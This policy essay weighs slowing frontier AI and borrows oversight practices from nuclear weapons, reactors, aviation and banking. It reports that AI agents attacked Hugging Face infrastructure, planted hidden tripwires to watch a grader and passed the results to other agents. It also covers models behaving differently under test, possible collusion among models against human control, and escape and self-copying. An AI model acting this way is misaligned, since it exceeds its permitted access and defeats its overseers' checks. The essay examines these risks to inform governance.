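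Altman says he has discussed with White House officials the need to pace development. But Trump opposes binding rules, and the head of his Super Intelligence Force stresses the risk of not being first. China's government calls for international rules on AI and in July 2025 proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. But it also wants faster development at home and objects to American controls on advanced chips. Neither government has publicly offered to slow its own companies if the other does the same. Eisenhower made a conditional offer of this kind in 1958, to suspend nuclear tests.

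The AI Futures Project thinks it would be useful for the United States to start slowing down alone. Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of American ones, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy or steal. The government could tighten its limits if China adopted similar ones and relax them if China sped up. This is another conditional promise, and it works only if the government can tell what Chinese laboratories are doing.

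### The case against slowing down

If advanced AI would save lives, delaying it would lead to some deaths that it could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually prevented 1 per cent of those deaths, a six-month delay would mean about 300,000 more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 27,000. Someone who thinks the danger is remote, or that six months would do nothing to reduce it, has good reason to object to the delay.

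A long stop could also hurt people financially, even those who have never used a chatbot. Axios reported in July that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

A pause may also delay AI development by less than its length. Companies could use the time to build data centres, prepare training data and find more efficient ways to run models, then advance quickly when the pause ended. The Soviet Union prepared for its nuclear tests of autumn 1961 during a pause in testing.

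The strongest objection to a permanent ban, such as the one Sanders and Casar propose, is the surveillance that enforcing it might require. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 100,000 chips today and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year, a rate that Anthropic's policy uses as an example. The same run would need about 400 chips after five years and two after ten. Inspectors who began by watching a few enormous buildings would eventually have to watch ordinary offices and homes. A government able to do that could also monitor much else that people do with computers, and an international body with the same power would be hard for any electorate to remove.

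Supporters of a ban can reasonably answer that it would slow the research that makes training cheaper, and that limiting chip production would be much less intrusive than searching homes. But a ban lasting decades would still need surveillance. A slowdown of months or a few years would need far less, because the most capable models still depend on very large numbers of chips in places that inspectors can find.

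## Where does the comparison with war and nuclear weapons fail?

Inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme can search for uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and radioactive. Nothing that goes into a frontier model is as easy to trace, and some critics think this alone makes the nuclear comparison a poor guide to policy. Other differences are more relevant to who should approve a training run or a release, and how sure that person should be.

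### Plutonium and model weights

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, in which a group of countries controls materials that others can't get elsewhere and supplies them only for peaceful use. AI has no such material. Advanced chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But chips are reportedly being smuggled into China on a large scale, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a model needs.

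Model weights are harder to contain than warheads because a thief who steals a file of weights can make any number of copies. AI Frontiers also argues that an AI treaty has no obvious line to draw, because the value of AI rises gradually, whereas even a single crude bomb changes a country's standing. It concedes that superintelligence might create such a line, but considers the idea ambiguous and unproven.

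The rate of progress is also hard to inspect. Amodei cites SALT, the American-Soviet arms talks of the 1970s, as a model for an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, objects that satellites can count the missiles SALT capped, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside.

The best reply is that nuclear controls also did little more than delay a determined state. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. The delay is much shorter with AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists and prominent critics of the nuclear comparison, estimate that widely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. They accept that even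 a short delay can help defenders prepare, and Anthropic and OpenAI gave this reason for releasing their models most capable of cyberattacks to selected users first.

The ease of copying AI is therefore a strong argument against any plan to keep it from other countries permanently. It matters much less for who decides inside a company, because a company can withhold its own model whatever its rivals have. If anything, it strengthens the case for requiring senior approval before a company publishes model weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

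### Where the physics stops

A nuclear weapon designer can start from measured nuclear reactions, but no comparable theory exists for a trained AI model. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor recognise two sound ways to estimate a probability. One is to count past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, and the other is to calculate from a precise model, as a poker player does from the rules of the game. An AI catastrophe has no similar past cases and no precise model, so experts' probability estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude.

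In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, but further measurements ruled this out. Narayanan and Kapoor think a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI may likewise turn out to have no chance of happening. They conclude that governments should pay for research to find out, and should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

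The comparison with the asteroid fails in one respect. The asteroid stayed the same while astronomers measured it, but AI developers keep changing the models that researchers are trying to measure, so a finding about one model may not hold for the next. Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if it can arrive before the danger.

Physics was also only a partial help to the armed forces. They could use it to work out how a warhead would behave in a fire, but not whether deterrence would hold or whether a missile warning was real. For those questions they relied on rules of evidence, such as requiring two different kinds of sensor to agree. An AI company can adopt rules like that without a theory of trained models, but it would need such a theory to show that it had met a risk limit of one in a million.

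### Testing something that can respond

Unlike a warhead, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* describes how some agents in the Hugging Face incident planted hidden tripwires to watch what they took to be a grader and passed the results to other agents, although they understood that this could end their own run.

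An AI model is more like a missile crew than a missile, because crews know when inspectors are coming and want to look good. In 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that dozens of missile officers at Malmstrom had cheated on a proficiency test or had known about the cheating. The Air Force uses vetting and the two-person rule on the assumption that any one of these people could fail. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra, Narayanan says developers should similarly assume that every model can escape and copy itself, so that safety never depends on its being unable to.

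The two-person rule transfers badly to AI because two copies of a model, unlike two officers, share the same weights. A fault that makes one copy attack a server may also make the copy checking it approve the attack. Copies do not always behave alike, though. Some agents stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face, and one that refused called it "clearly infrastructure hacking". Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, worries that powerful misaligned systems might cooperate against human control. If they did, using a different model as the second checker would not be safe either. At least one safeguard should therefore be something other than a model, such as a human reviewer or the lack of a network connection.

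### One order and many small decisions

Before a launch order is given, there is a clear moment when someone can say no. A model becomes dangerous gradually, as staff add training tasks, connect it to new tools and give more teams access. Few of these steps look important enough for a chief executive. A company would get little done if it referred every step to its chief executive, but without referring any, it might build a very dangerous model without anyone having decided to.

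Much military work has the same problem, and the armed forces have workable answers to it. In Iraq, a strike needed approval from higher command if the expected harm exceeded a set figure. Naval Reactors sets limits in advance and lets the crew act freely within them. An AI company could let its engineers proceed until a run exceeded a stated amount of computation, gained a new kind of access or scored unexpectedly well on a dangerous task. The actions that are hardest to undo would need the most senior approval. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example. Using a much more capable model to develop its own successors is arguably another, because its flaws could pass to them.

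The comparison with a nuclear launch fails most completely on time. American presidents decide alone mainly because they might have less than ten minutes. Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run is six weeks, about 6,000 times as long. In that time a committee can read the evidence, outsiders can run their own tests and a company can appeal against a refusal, so the president's example doesn't justify a chief executive deciding alone.

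AI emergencies can also be fast, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their work in three days, but the urgent decision in such a case is whether to stop. A mistaken order to stop a training run wastes some computing time, so it is reasonable to let many people and automatic systems give one. Stopping a model already in service needs more care, because if hospitals or network defenders depend on it, switching it off could itself do harm, much as the reactor shutdown did aboard *Thresher*.

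### The cost of refusing

A nuclear deterrent succeeds if it is never used, whereas an AI model has to be used to be of any benefit. AI Frontiers predicts that most uses of AI will be commercial or, within the armed forces, tasks such as decision support. AI companies are also private businesses that earn money by going ahead.

The profit motive is a weak objection to borrowing from the military, because it makes an outside check more necessary. The Navy kept safety separate from output even though submarine captains have no profit motive. The benefits lost to delay are a stronger objection, which Narayanan and Kapoor raise in their 2026 essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) had asked whether AI was a normal technology. They read him as supporting "extraordinary" government action because AI was not normal.

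Narayanan and Kapoor consider a government intervention more extraordinary the more of these features it has: it acts on harm that has not yet happened, it restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of making law. The 18-day stop of June 2026 appears to have had all three. A statute that let an agency block a model after published tests, with a right of appeal, would still have the first two features, but it would not bypass normal lawmaking. They cite encryption as a historical warning. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. After courts and officials rolled back the restrictions, encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

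They would put the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Hospitals and power grid operators would get help finding flaws in their systems, and companies that make custom DNA would screen orders more carefully. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, even if its weights were stolen.

Resilience is less convincing as a complete answer. Governments have neglected it for years, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit. Attackers may also have a lasting advantage in some fields, which is why Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, thinks severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyberattacks. And a society cannot recover from a disaster that kills nearly everyone, which is the case the nuclear comparison was meant to address.

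### How the critics' view has changed

Cotra asked Narayanan what should happen if a trial found that AI could already guide high-school students through making smallpox. He said he would prefer tighter controls on laboratory materials, but he could see "some version of a pause being warranted" if the evidence was compelling and freely downloadable models did not have the same capability.

They disagreed mainly about how much warning there would be. Narayanan expected AI's effects on the world to build up gradually, leaving time to respond. Cotra feared that companies would use AI mostly to build better AI, so outsiders would notice very late. Narayanan agreed that his views would change substantially if AI systems inside the companies were leading teams and moving large sums of money, and he strongly supported rules that would let outsiders see whether this was happening.

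In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that his framework was correct "unless and until" there was a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. He said he took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, is a longer response to that summer's incidents. It agrees with security specialists that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It also accepts that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem. It calls for companies to be liable for what their agents do, and describes standards for how companies are organised as a key way to control the pace of frontier development.

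In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, among other things. Early results reassured them somewhat, because expert reviewers had rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. But they still expect very capable models to become widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on alignment or non-proliferation.

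The incidents fit part of the original argument made by critics who reject the nuclear weapons comparison. In 2025 they predicted that a system which misinterpreted its instructions would fail at something minor before anyone trusted it with something important, and the Hugging Face attack came early enough for OpenAI to change its practices. But the failure also damaged a company that never agreed to take part in the test. The critics also ask for organisational standards, which is quite close to what the US Navy did after *Thresher*.

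### Reactors, aircraft and banks

For accidents with civilian products that use AI, Narayanan and Kapoor call nuclear weapons "the wrong analogy" and nuclear power the right one. A reactor accident mostly harms the country that allowed it, so each government has its own reason to insist on safety, and no country raced to build unsafe power stations. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) applies the comparison to AI development itself, comparing a misaligned AI that takes control to a reactor meltdown. It is doubtful that harm from such an AI would stay local, since agents with internet access can reach another country as easily as the next building.

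Treating AI like nuclear power would move the main decision earlier. An American operator needs a federal licence before building a plant, and government inspectors work at the site for as long as the plant runs. An AI company would have to make its safety case before a large training run and satisfy inspectors during it. The company would also have to pay for more of any damage. Nuclear operators can be liable for harm caused by others if the operators' security was inadequate, so an AI company might be liable for harm done with stolen model weights. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American operators' liability at the insurance available to the industry. This lets victims collect quickly, but someone else must bear losses above the cap, and losses from an AI catastrophe could far exceed any cap.

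Japan's experience is a warning against relying on licences alone. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in the country's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Operators could follow formal procedures while serious problems persisted.

Amodei prefers to compare AI with aviation, at least for now, because aeroplanes, like AI, are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. His June 2026 proposal for mandatory safety tests therefore puts the main decision at release. He adds that the most powerful AI systems may one day look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter rules.

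Following aviation's rules would also mean more paperwork. The standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires developers to document their work and trace it through the software's whole life, so that an auditor can check why each part is there. An AI company could do this for its training data, tests and decisions, but not for the weights, which no engineer wrote. Certification can also fail. American regulators left much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft in the United States for 20 months.

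AI Frontiers also praises aviation, but for its international standards. It proposes regulating AI through existing bodies that oversee particular uses, like the US Food and Drug Administration or the International Civil Aviation Organization. This would work well for a medical chatbot but would do little about a model that causes harm during training, before it has a particular use.

Bank supervisors oversee a whole firm. That approach suits AI companies in one respect, because much of the danger lies in internal work that never becomes a product. Under this model, embedded evaluators like METR's team at Anthropic would work for a regulator that could order changes. American law also requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels, and an AI law could similarly require them to halt training at a company that left serious security flaws unrepaired for too long. But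 AI has no equivalent of capital, a single measure of how much loss a firm can absorb. Inspection also does not guarantee that problems are fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023.

### Which military practices carry over

The case for a sole commander fails because frontier AI development lacks the time pressure that justifies one. Numerical limits like the Walske criteria can't be applied to AI until the science can support them. Permanent non-proliferation looks unworkable for software, although restricting a dangerous model for a few months can still be useful.

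The practices that carry over to AI development come mostly from guarding weapons and running reactors. An AI company can give safety staff authority that does not depend on the people waiting for the model, refer decisions to more senior people as the possible harm grows, and let anyone halt a run that looks wrong. Civil nuclear power and aviation teach much of this too, so a reader who dislikes the military comparison loses little by starting from them. Nuclear security adds long practice in guarding against theft and against insiders who know how the checks work. Aviation has no similar experience with the possibility that an AI model might try to pass its own inspection.
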